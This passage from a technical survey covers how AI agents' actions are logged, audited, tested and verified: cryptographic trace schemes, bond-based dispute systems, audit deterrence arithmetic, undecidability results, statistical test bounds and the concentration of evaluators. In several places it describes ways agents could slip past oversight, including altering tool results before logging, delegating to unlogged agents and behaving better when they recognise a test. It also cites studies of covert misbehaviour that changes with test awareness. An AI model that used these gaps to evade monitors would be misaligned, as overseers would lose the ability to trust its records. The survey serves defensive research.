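The scheme protects a record after the harness has written it, but relies on the harness to record events accurately. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider connects the recording software to every path the agent can use to call a tool, and that the agent can't change the harness or invent approvals. If an agent can alter what a tool returns before the harness records it, the log will preserve a false result. If the agent hands work to another agent that keeps no such log, the second agent's actions won't appear in the trace.

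Some tools also provide too little information about what they do. In July 2026, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake in a command and deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. A log could show whether the user had approved that exact command, but not which files the command would delete.

Even a valid claim may go unpaid for some time. A reserve of $6,000 covers ten payouts of $600, and an eleventh claim waits until someone adds money or an earlier claim fails. A dishonest provider could also break its promise in sessions with itself and claim the reserve before real customers do. Users can check the reserve before each session, but the provider could still empty it before they file a claim.

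Users must also trust the verifier, which creates risks if many providers rely on the same one. A provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran φ correctly on the committed trace, without revealing the trace to anyone. The researchers suggested this but did not build it.

### What ran, what was done and whether it was right

Other proposals secure different evidence. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) records whether each action had permission. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proves where an agent's output came from. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes paying people to find errors in results.

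| System | What ran? | What was done? | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | no | yes, for recorded tool calls | only under the registered promises |
| Proof of Execution | only as the operator declares it | yes, for actions within its boundary | only whether the action had permission |
| VET | yes, if the outside services are honest | partly, for calls that have proofs | no |
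| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | yes | no | no |
| Operator | no | only through the evidence the agent submits | only if someone finds the error and the verifiers agree |

**Proof of Execution** starts from a contract, a machine-readable list of what an agent may do and for how long. The language model can only propose actions. A gateway allows or denies each one, a separate executor carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder signs and chains every event. Only the executor holds the passwords needed to change anything, and it must wait for the recorder to acknowledge an action before completing it. As long as those passwords don't leak, the agent can't change anything without the change being logged.

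In tests on a single machine, this added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every log in which the researchers had altered events or bypassed the gateway. As Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, this follows from the design, so the trials don't show how the system would resist an attacker who stole a signing key. They also warn that a valid proof doesn't mean the contract was well chosen.

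**VET** (Verifiable Execution Traces) addresses a different kind of fraud, in which a company that hosts a supposedly independent trading agent could write a decision itself and present it as the agent's. VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools, along with a way to check the output of each. When the agent contacts a model over the internet, an outside notary takes part in the encrypted connection and signs a commitment to the exchange without being able to read it. The host can later reveal parts of the exchange and keep others, such as its password, hidden.

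The first message in a conversation typically took 15% to 80% longer than an ordinary call. The 32nd took about two to eight times as long as an ordinary call, because the notary had to handle a much longer exchange. This delay is tolerable for an agent that trades occasionally, but less so for a customer waiting in a chat.

VET proves that a particular service returned an answer, but not that the service ran the model it advertises. The host can also choose which answers to reveal. For example, it could ask the model ten times whether to buy a share, get nine noes and one yes, and publish only the yes, with a genuine proof.

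Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the service, because they can show that a particular model produced a particular output. However, in late 2025, Grigor and colleagues estimated that such proofs take roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much work as running the computation. At that rate, proving a reply that normally takes one second would take between about two minutes and nearly three hours. In their comparison, a proof for a network with only 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds per output, and even optimised systems could handle only small or medium-sized models, about the scale of GPT-2. Proving that a short predicate ran correctly on a trace should take far less computation than proving what a large model computed.

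**Operator** is the only one of these systems that tries to settle whether a result was right for any task. An agent that accepts a task posts a bond and submits its result with evidence. Anyone can challenge the result during a fixed period, and a verifier decides the dispute. Anyone can also challenge the ruling, which sends the dispute to a new verifier. This repeats until nobody challenges a ruling within its challenge period. An agent or verifier that made a mistake loses its bond.

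Shi and Joo argue that this works if checking is profitable:

`B > F / Pₑ`

where B is the bond, F is the cost of a challenge and Pₑ is the estimated probability of an error. Suppose the bond is $500 and a challenge costs $20. If 10% of results are wrong, a challenger gains 0.1 × $500 − $20 = $30 on average. If only 2% are wrong, the challenger loses $10 on average, so nobody has a financial reason to look for the remaining errors. The bond would have to exceed $1,000. Shi and Joo suggest subsidising challengers where errors are rare or hard to notice.

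The system covers only tasks where someone can demonstrate an error at reasonable cost. It could check a claim that a program passes certain tests, but not settle a dispute about whether an agent chose a pleasant hotel. Without reported experiments, it remains unclear whether enough challengers would take part or how often the verifiers would be right.

### When the threat of an audit deters a violation

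Checking every record can take a lot of resources. PeerReview's message traffic grows with the square of the number of machines if the system must detect every fault, but only logarithmically if it may miss some. This makes random audits attractive, as long as they still discourage violations.

A violation worth g to the provider doesn't pay if

`a × s × L > g`

where a is the probability of an audit, s is the chance that the evidence survives until then, and L is everything the provider loses if the audit finds the violation, including any gain it has to give back.

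Suppose the trip-booking provider earns a $40 commission whenever its agent exceeds the $500 payment cap. Auditors check 10% of runs, the evidence survives in 80% of cases, and a proven violation costs the provider $600. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $600 = $48, so the violation is unprofitable. If the provider deletes enough records that the evidence survives in only 50% of cases, the expected loss falls to $30 and the violation becomes profitable. To deter it again, auditors would have to check more than 13.3% of runs, or a proven violation would have to cost the provider more than $800.

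More audits may not help if they lead the provider to hide more evidence. If auditors check 20% of runs but the chance that evidence survives falls to 30%, the provider's expected loss is only $36. Secure records are therefore worth more than can be judged from their detection rate alone. Under the insurance scheme, a missing record counts against the provider, so the provider can no longer reduce its expected loss by destroying evidence covered by a customer's checkpoint. With a 10% chance of a claim, that loss would be $60.

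The insurance scheme weakens this deterrent by allowing only one payout per promise in each session. If the agent made 20 excessive payments in one session, the provider would earn $800 in commission and pay out at most $600. The provider would profit even if detection were certain, unless it also had to return the commission.

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested audits in a simulation with two GPT-4.1 agents. A trader proposed trades and made claims about their risk, and a risk manager approved or rejected each trade. In one setting, the trader gained 2 points for an approved trade and lost 1 if an audit found a false claim. By the researchers' formula, the chance of detection had to be about two thirds to deter lying, but audits took place 30% of the time. Even so, only 0.4% of the approved trades broke the rules.

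The researchers interpret this as evidence that audits deter deception. But in their main experiment, the share of bad approvals was below 1% even without audits, so something else must have kept it low, possibly the model's ordinary behaviour or the risk manager's other rules. The simulation does show that claims an auditor can check are useful. With them, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades that were within the rules, compared with 9% or less without them.

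Financial penalties work only on those who respond to them. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may be less effective for AI agents, whose decisions can be hard to interpret and happen at great speed and scale. It therefore makes more sense to penalise the provider, which can retrain or restrict its agent. Penalties also give the provider a reason to prevent accidents. If an error would cost it $48 on average, it gains by spending up to that amount on prevention.

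Monitoring can also flag suspected violations faster than people can confirm them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to find violations, and concludes that partial investment can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When human review is the bottleneck, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the number of violations detected.

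Suppose software screens 10,000 runs, 100 of which contain violations. It detects 80% of these and raises false alarms on 7.4% of the clean runs, similar to the rates in the insurance tests. That gives 80 correct flags and about 733 false ones. If reviewers have time to check 200 flags chosen at random, they will confirm about 20 violations. Detecting every violation would raise this only to 24, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 36.

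### Record-keeping under the AI AGENT Act

Private schemes like these depend on providers choosing to keep good records. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some providers to do so. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. It was still a bill in late August, when *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) described its main provisions.

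The bill covers "custodial user agents", which people authorise to act for them online. These agents would generally have to keep real-time records of the actions they take for users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, would identify or develop standards for auditable records and for verifying that a user had authorised an agent. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), the bill would also impose a duty of loyalty to the user and limit the commercial use of personal data.

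According to DLA Piper (2026), the June draft of the bill defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform. This definition leaves out many agents. An airline's own customer-service agent, for example, would probably not qualify, so the bill may not help a customer who needs that agent's records.

Even for the agents it covers, the bill doesn't expressly require companies to link their records. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

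Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's instruction into a signed rule, which the user approves before the agent starts. Every request would carry a reference number for the task, and each company would keep that number in its records. The shop would check the rule at checkout and refuse any purchase that broke it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already records the user's approved limits and what each participant saw, but it doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

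Standards for such cases may take longer. In a draft paper from February 2026, NIST proposed starting with agents that operate inside a single organisation, where they are easier to control and observe. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources from this initial work, and said it might cover public-facing agents and individual users' agents later.

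## Can one verifier work for every agent and every domain?

A company whose agents book flights, pay invoices and schedule medical appointments would rather buy one verifier than build three. Such a verifier faces three different limits. For some questions about programs, no general method exists, however much computing power the verifier has. Some violations are so rare that nobody can run enough tests to exclude them. And some verdicts depend on facts that the trace doesn't contain. Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out a single verifier, but their arguments often conflate these limits, which have different remedies.

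### Rice's theorem and the payment agent

Claims that a universal verifier is impossible usually start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to "never sends an unauthorised payment" because that describes what a program does. It doesn't apply to properties of how the code is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which a simple program can check.

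The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, so the decider would be wrong about that program.

Now suppose that a verifier V could read any agent's code and always determine whether the agent will ever send an unauthorised payment. Take any program M and any input w, and write an agent that works like this:

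1. It runs M on w internally, without contacting anything outside.
2. If M stops, it sends $1 to an account that its user never approved.

The agent sends an unauthorised payment if and only if M stops on w. V could therefore be used to determine whether M stops on w. No program can determine this for every M and w, so V cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction and gives a concrete example. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. A verifier would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program, even though the program is short and readable.

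Rice's original theorem is about the results programs return, but an agent can make a harmful payment and then run forever without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore proves a version for sequences of actions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) covers interactive agents by treating the agent and its environment as one computation.

A ban on unauthorised payments is a safety property, so a finite run can prove a violation but not permanent compliance. Pérez-Acle proves that no other kind of machine-checkable evidence can establish permanent compliance for every safe program. His proof uses a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A verifier that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the search never succeeds, and the program is safe but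 has no certificate.

For some rules, a tester can't always confirm even a violation. Suppose an agent's report must not depend on a secret, and a tester runs the agent with two different secrets. If one run has produced a report and the other has produced nothing yet, the tester can't tell whether the second run has stopped or is only slow.

### How far the proofs reach

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will always meet a given standard. He defines an agent as a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and a standard as a set of acceptable histories. The proof applies to any standard that forbids something and always leaves the agent an acceptable option. He concludes that researchers should stop using words like "guarantee" about general AI.

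Jilk accepts that people can still prove by hand that a particular agent meets a standard, although they need a new proof for each version of its code. His case against guarantees therefore rests at least as much on the fact that rules govern an agent's actions, but people care about the consequences, and nobody has a model of the world good enough to predict them all.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorem but recommend building agents from parts with proven properties instead of verifying arbitrary agents afterwards. In one of their designs, a judge function accepts or rejects each model output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. This works only if the model always finishes, because otherwise there is no output to judge. A language model with a length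 limit finishes each reply, but an agent calls the model in a loop that may never end, so the design also needs a limit on the number of steps. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge function, so the problem of specification remains.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that the problem remains in another form when agents are restricted to finite machines. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can certify every property that holds across all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no program can decide, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether it will remain safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

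That conclusion goes further than the proof, which rules out only a single procedure that works for all self-modifying systems. Some changes can be proved harmless. Suppose a fixed gateway holds the only password for making payments and blocks any payment the user hasn't approved. A proof about the gateway will still hold however often the agent behind it rewrites itself, provided that the agent can't alter the gateway or obtain the password.

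A company needs a verdict only on the agent it runs, not on every possible program, and it can often choose how that agent works. As Amer and colleagues point out, engineers have formally verified an operating-system kernel, which is a complex program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof about one system.

Another option is to restrict what an agent may run. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that rules about behaviour can become decidable if agents have to use a limited programming language, although they can then do less. Similarly, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. This kind of check can exclude many safe cases. Pérez-Acle examined all possible models of a small machine and applied a crude rule that rejected any model containing the forbidden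 action, even where the machine could never reach it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

A harness can enforce many business rules by checking each action before it happens, without predicting the agent's behaviour. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that Rice's theorem covers. This is correct if the verifier has to work out from the agent's code what it will do, but a harness that sees every refund request can refuse those above the limit. Amer and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can block all forbidden sequences and no permitted ones if and only if a program can decide which sequences are forbidden.

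A monitor loses this advantage when the harm comes from the content the agent sends. If the agent writes a program and emails it to someone, the monitor has to determine what the program will do when the recipient runs it, and Rice's theorem applies again.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a verifier will be wrong. In Pérez-Acle's simulation of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% performed the forbidden action. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that defeat a verifier were therefore rare among random ones. They matter more when somebody has a reason to write one, and an agent that writes its own code could also write one. Random programs of this size are a poor model of real agents, so the percentages don't apply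 to them.

### When a question is decidable but too large

If an agent can be in only finitely many states, a program can in principle check them all. Suppose k yes-or-no facts describe the agent's situation, such as whether the customer has paid, whether the flight is on time and whether the customer has a bag. Each added fact doubles the number of states, so there are `2^k` of them. Engineers call this rapid growth state explosion. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion states per second.

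| Facts (k) | States | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about a second |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | more than 36 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

A real agent has far more than 100 such facts. A customer's message of only 20 characters, at 8 bits per character, is 160 bits long, so it has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values.

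Verification remains hard even when each run has a time limit. If agents may run for at most T steps, a verifier can run each one for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. A faster verifier that only reads the code can't always be right, because an agent could run that verifier on its own code and, if the verdict arrived in time, do the opposite. Pérez-Acle proves that any verifier that is always right must take close to T steps on some agents, so in the worst case it is barely faster than the sandbox.

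Verifiers can often avoid state explosion by ignoring facts that don't affect the rule. For "no cancellation before confirmation", it doesn't matter whether the flight is on time, so a verifier can treat states that differ only in that fact as one. Coarser groupings save more work but raise false alarms when they combine safe and unsafe states.

The explosion also affects only verifiers that examine every possible run in advance. A program can check one recorded trace against the cancellation rule by reading each line once and tracking whether the customer has said yes. This is a strong practical reason to check agents during and after use, even though each check covers only one run.

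### What a clean test record shows

If proof is out of reach, a company can test the agent many times and count violations. Let q be the probability that a single run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs contain none is `(1 − q)ⁿ`. A tester who sees n clean runs can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of q that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

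`(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05`

Taking logarithms gives

`n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3`

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the upper bound is

`q ≈ 3/n`

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to safety tests of AI models and credits the statistical result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The 80 clean runs in Pandey and colleagues' leak test give a bound of 3/80, or 3.75%, close to the exact 3.7%.

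A tester needs about three million clean runs to show that an agent breaks a rule in at most one run in a million. Sauron costs about $3 per run, so judging them all would cost about $9 million. A rate this low can still matter, because an agent that handles ten million requests a year would break the rule about ten times.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier detects every violation. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to `3/(s × n)`. On customer-service tasks, the insurance checks detected about 60% of the runs with violations. At that rate, three million clean verdicts would support a bound of only one in 600,000.

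Using the agent in several domains multiplies the testing required. Suppose a tester divides three million runs without a violation equally among twenty domains. The average violation rate over this mix is then at most one in a million, but each domain has only 150,000 runs, enough to show a rate of at most one in 50,000. The agent could break the rule once in every 50,000 banking runs and never in the other domains, and the average would still be one in a million.

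Testing twenty domains separately also makes a misleading result more likely. If the true rate in every domain were exactly 3/n, each domain would have a 5% chance of a clean record, and the chance of at least one clean record would be `1 − 0.95²⁰`, or 64%. To keep the overall chance of a misleading result below 5%, a tester can allow each domain only a 0.25% chance. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the bound for each domain becomes 6/n.

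| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| At most one violation in a thousand runs, in one domain | 3,000 |
| At most one in a million, in one domain | 3 million |
| At most one in a million, on average over twenty domains | 3 million |
| At most one in a million in each of twenty domains, with each claim taken separately | 60 million |
| At most one in a million in all twenty domains at once | 120 million |

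Tests that try to provoke a violation can provide much more evidence per run than ordinary test prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed attack is nine times as likely if the agent is safe. With ordinary test prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 runs without a violation to get equally strong evidence that the violation rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the tester has to know how well the attack distinguishes safe agents from unsafe ones, because an attack that succeeds equally often against both provides no evidence.

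The formula fails if the runs are not independent. Suppose a faulty software update makes every run on one day break the rule. A thousand clean runs, all from a day without the fault, would then be weak evidence about other days.

The claim that a test record supports also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent tested on a dangerous task with four steps, which failed all ten attempts at each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

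### When use differs from the test

The bound of 3/n applies only to the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution that a statistical test needs. Suppose the airline's agent breaks a rule in 1% of group bookings and in no other cases. Group bookings make up 0.1% of the test but 10% of real use, so the violation rate is 0.001% in the test and 0.1% in use. Ten thousand test runs would have a 90% chance of showing no violations, and the tester would then report an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the rate in use.

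A tester who knows roughly how use differs from the test can correct for this. If no kind of case is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the bound becomes `3c/n`. Group bookings are 100 times as common in use as in the test, so the ten thousand clean runs support a bound no tighter than 3%.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave better during it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they then act differently.

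Some evidence suggests that agents behave differently when they think they are being tested. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score cannot reveal a difference between behaviour in test-like and ordinary situations. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, an agent that always complies in test-like situations and never in ordinary ones has the same average as an agent that complies half the time in both.

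Suppose an agent never breaks the rule when it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share m of the tests. If recognition doesn't depend on the kind of case, only the unrecognised tests count as evidence, and the bound is `3/(m × n)`. If m is 10%, three million clean runs support a bound of one in 100,000. If m is zero, clean runs are no evidence of how the agent behaves in use.

Measuring m is hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in ordinary traffic. This comparison can reveal unrealistic tests, but the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

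Checking a random sample of real runs helps with both problems, because the cases come from actual use and the agent has fewer signs that it is being tested. The sample still has to be large, and the violations it reveals have already happened. When there are too few runs to decide, the verifier should return an inconclusive result. *AgentAssay* (2026) passes an agent only if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, fails it only if the whole interval is below, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

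### When two users leave the same trace

More tests don't help if the trace lacks the fact needed to judge the run. Among the travellers who asked for "a good flight to Denver", the thrifty one wants the $300 flight A, and the one with uncertain plans would rather pay $450 for a refundable ticket. Both send the same message, and the agent makes the same tool calls and books flight A for both. If the agent must book each traveller's best flight, it meets that standard for the thrifty traveller and violates it for the other, but both runs leave the same trace T.

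A verifier that sees only the trace must be wrong about one of them if it has to choose between "met" and "violated":

- The verdict V(T) depends only on T, so both runs get the same verdict.
- If the verdict is "met", it is wrong for the traveller with uncertain plans.
- If the verdict is "violated", it is wrong for the thrifty traveller.

Choosing at random doesn't help on average. Let p be the share of thrifty travellers among those who leave this trace, and let a be the probability that the verifier passes it. The verifier is wrong when it fails a thrifty traveller's run or passes one of the others, so its expected error rate is

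`p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = p + a(1 − 2p)`

This is a straight line in a, so its lowest point is at a = 0 or a = 1. The minimum error is therefore

`min(p, 1 − p)`

If 70% of these travellers are thrifty, the verifier does best by passing every run, and it is wrong 30% of the time. If 95% are thrifty, its error rate falls to 5%, but it is still wrong about every traveller with uncertain plans. A better model or a faster computer would not lower either error rate.

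A verifier that can return "undetermined" avoids these errors, but somebody then has to decide whether the case is worth asking the traveller about.

The same reasoning applies to what an agent would do outside a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests can't distinguish between two explanations of an agent when both predict the same observations in every test, even if they predict different behaviour elsewhere. To show that such agents are possible, he trained a small language model that complied when the signs of a test were explicit and behaved differently when they were only implicit. Tests can still find failures and measure compliance under the tested conditions, so Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless.

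This limit comes from the verifier's inputs, so adding the missing fact would fix it. If the traveller had said that her plans might change, the two traces would differ and a verifier could judge both correctly. The verifier could also receive her preferences separately, as the ideal verifier V(T, φ, P) does.

### One method, many standards

The case for general verifiers depends on distinguishing a universal method from a universal standard. A universal method is one procedure that takes each domain's rules and each user's preferences as inputs, whereas a universal standard applies the same rules to everyone.

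A universal standard fails for the same reason as a verifier that ignores preferences. Suppose an agent sends a customer's diagnosis to a specialist's office. This may be what a clinic's referral agent should do, but a serious breach if an airline's agent does it. If the two traces are the same and don't identify the domain, a verifier without the domain's rules must be wrong about one of them.

Some rules seem to suit almost every domain, such as bans on inventing tool results, altering logs or exceeding the user's permission. But applying even these rules usually requires local information. At a bank or an airline, for example, a verifier can't tell whether an agent exceeded the user's permission without knowing what that user permitted.

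A universal method is much more realistic. The monitor Amer and colleagues describe works the same way for any rule that a program can decide. Agent-C already uses one solver for both airline and retail rules. A program that evaluates temporal logic runs the same way whether `cancel` refers to a flight or a hospital appointment. Microsoft's Universal Verifier is also general because it writes a new rubric for each task, though it has so far been tested only on web tasks. But its assumptions about what a reasonable user would forgive are part of a standard and won't suit every domain.

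Even with a general method, each domain needs its own preparation. Jilk proposed a "deontological governor", which checks each action just before the agent carries it out. He expected each project to need its own governor, because the same inputs and outputs mean different things in different systems. He also expected any change to the agent's sensors or actuators to require new rules. Today's equivalent is writing a domain's specification and connecting it to the right events in the harness.

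How much testing a new domain needs depends on the kind of verifier. If engineers prove that a logic checker evaluates formulas correctly, the proof holds in every domain, so they only have to check the new domain's rules and the facts extracted from the trace. A language model that interprets rules has no such proof, and its error rates change from one domain to another. A company that uses such a model in twenty domains has to measure its accuracy in each of them, with a large enough sample every time.

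Someone also has to check the verifier. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that each verifier needs another to confirm it, so confidence can grow but never become certainty. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI systems that supervise other AI systems, arguing that a supervisor able to fully audit a general agent would itself be a general agent, and equally hard to certify.

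This regress is less serious when the verifier only has to check a proof that someone else supplies. In proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that it follows the rules, and a fixed checker confirms every step. Finding the proof may take a powerful system, but the checker can be small enough for people to examine closely. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits itself. A proof checker doesn't need this much memory because it doesn't have to decide every case. It rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is safe.

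Yampolskiy also calls a verifier "relative" if its approval doesn't guarantee that other verifiers would agree. Any verifier that takes its rules as an input is relative in a similar way, since the same trace can pass under one airline's policy and fail under another's. Its certificates should therefore list the rules, preferences and records it used.

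## What are the risks when a few verifiers do most of the checking?

An organisation that certifies agents needs the skill to judge them and enough credibility for others to trust its verdict. Perhaps only a few organisations will have both.

Fixed costs are one reason a few verifiers do most of the checking. Preparing a verifier for a new domain costs about the same however many runs it later judges. Suppose that writing the rules and labelling enough runs to measure the error rate costs $300,000. A firm that judges 100,000 runs has to recover $3 from each, while a firm that judges ten million has to recover $0.03.

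Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give further reasons why a few verifiers might do most of the checking. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The supply of human experts may shrink, because agents are taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge quality, and senior experts are turning their knowledge into training data for their replacements. Customers also want somebody to pay when an approved agent causes a loss, which requires large reserves. A certificate is also worth more when more people recognise it, so Catalini and colleagues expect network effects in "trusted outcomes".

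Together these forces favour a specialised oligopoly, in which a few firms with scarce experts, private data on past failures and large financial reserves do most of the verification. An economic model predicts this, but nobody has yet measured the market shares that would test it. The prediction also depends on verification staying expensive, which is doubtful for routine checks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, Jev, gave 5,003 verdicts for about six cents in total. Concentration is therefore more likely in work that needs access to a company's internal systems, or a promise to cover losses, than in reading ordinary traces. Catalini and colleagues would object that cheap AI checks create false confidence, because the AI doing the checking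 shares blind spots with the agent it checks.

Verification can also become concentrated without any firm dominating the market if many verifiers run on the same few models. FormalJudge, the Universal Verifier and Sauron all produced their main results with models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two airlines that buy verifiers from competing suppliers may therefore get verdicts from the same model.

### Who assesses the leading developers now

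The concentration of checking is easiest to see at the companies that develop the most capable models. In a pilot, one non-profit, METR, assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Developers have since started to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Supporters argue that this is needed because many problems arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because its causes arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and wants this work, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

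Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team such access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others. A month later, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment, or that of their successors, during training, evaluation and internal use.

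The terms differ a lot, even between two reviews of the same company's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR before the new access began. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later.

| Assessment | What the assessor could see | Control over publication |
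|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | the internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and redacted nothing |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, 5 November | a private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | training, evaluation and internal deployment, within agreed limits | Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

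Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Verifiers also differ in how they are funded. METR depends on donations. It has in the past accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies, but no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research charges its clients market rates and does not accept payment that depends on its results. It also bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest.

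These assessors examine the model an agent runs on and the company that trained it. None of them checks whether an airline's agent, for example, follows the fare rules. A mistake in their assessments could affect every agent built on that model and every verifier that uses it as a judge.

### Two verifiers with the same blind spot

A second verifier helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share p of violations, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

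`p² + ρ × p(1 − p)`

If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, the correlation between their misses, ρ, is zero and 1% of errors get past both. If ρ is 0.6, the share that gets past both rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The second verifier then catches only 36% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly different models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They judged 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer to each. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. If verifiers' misses correlated to the same degree, two verifiers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss between 2.4% and 6.4% of them,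 or 4.5% at the average correlation.

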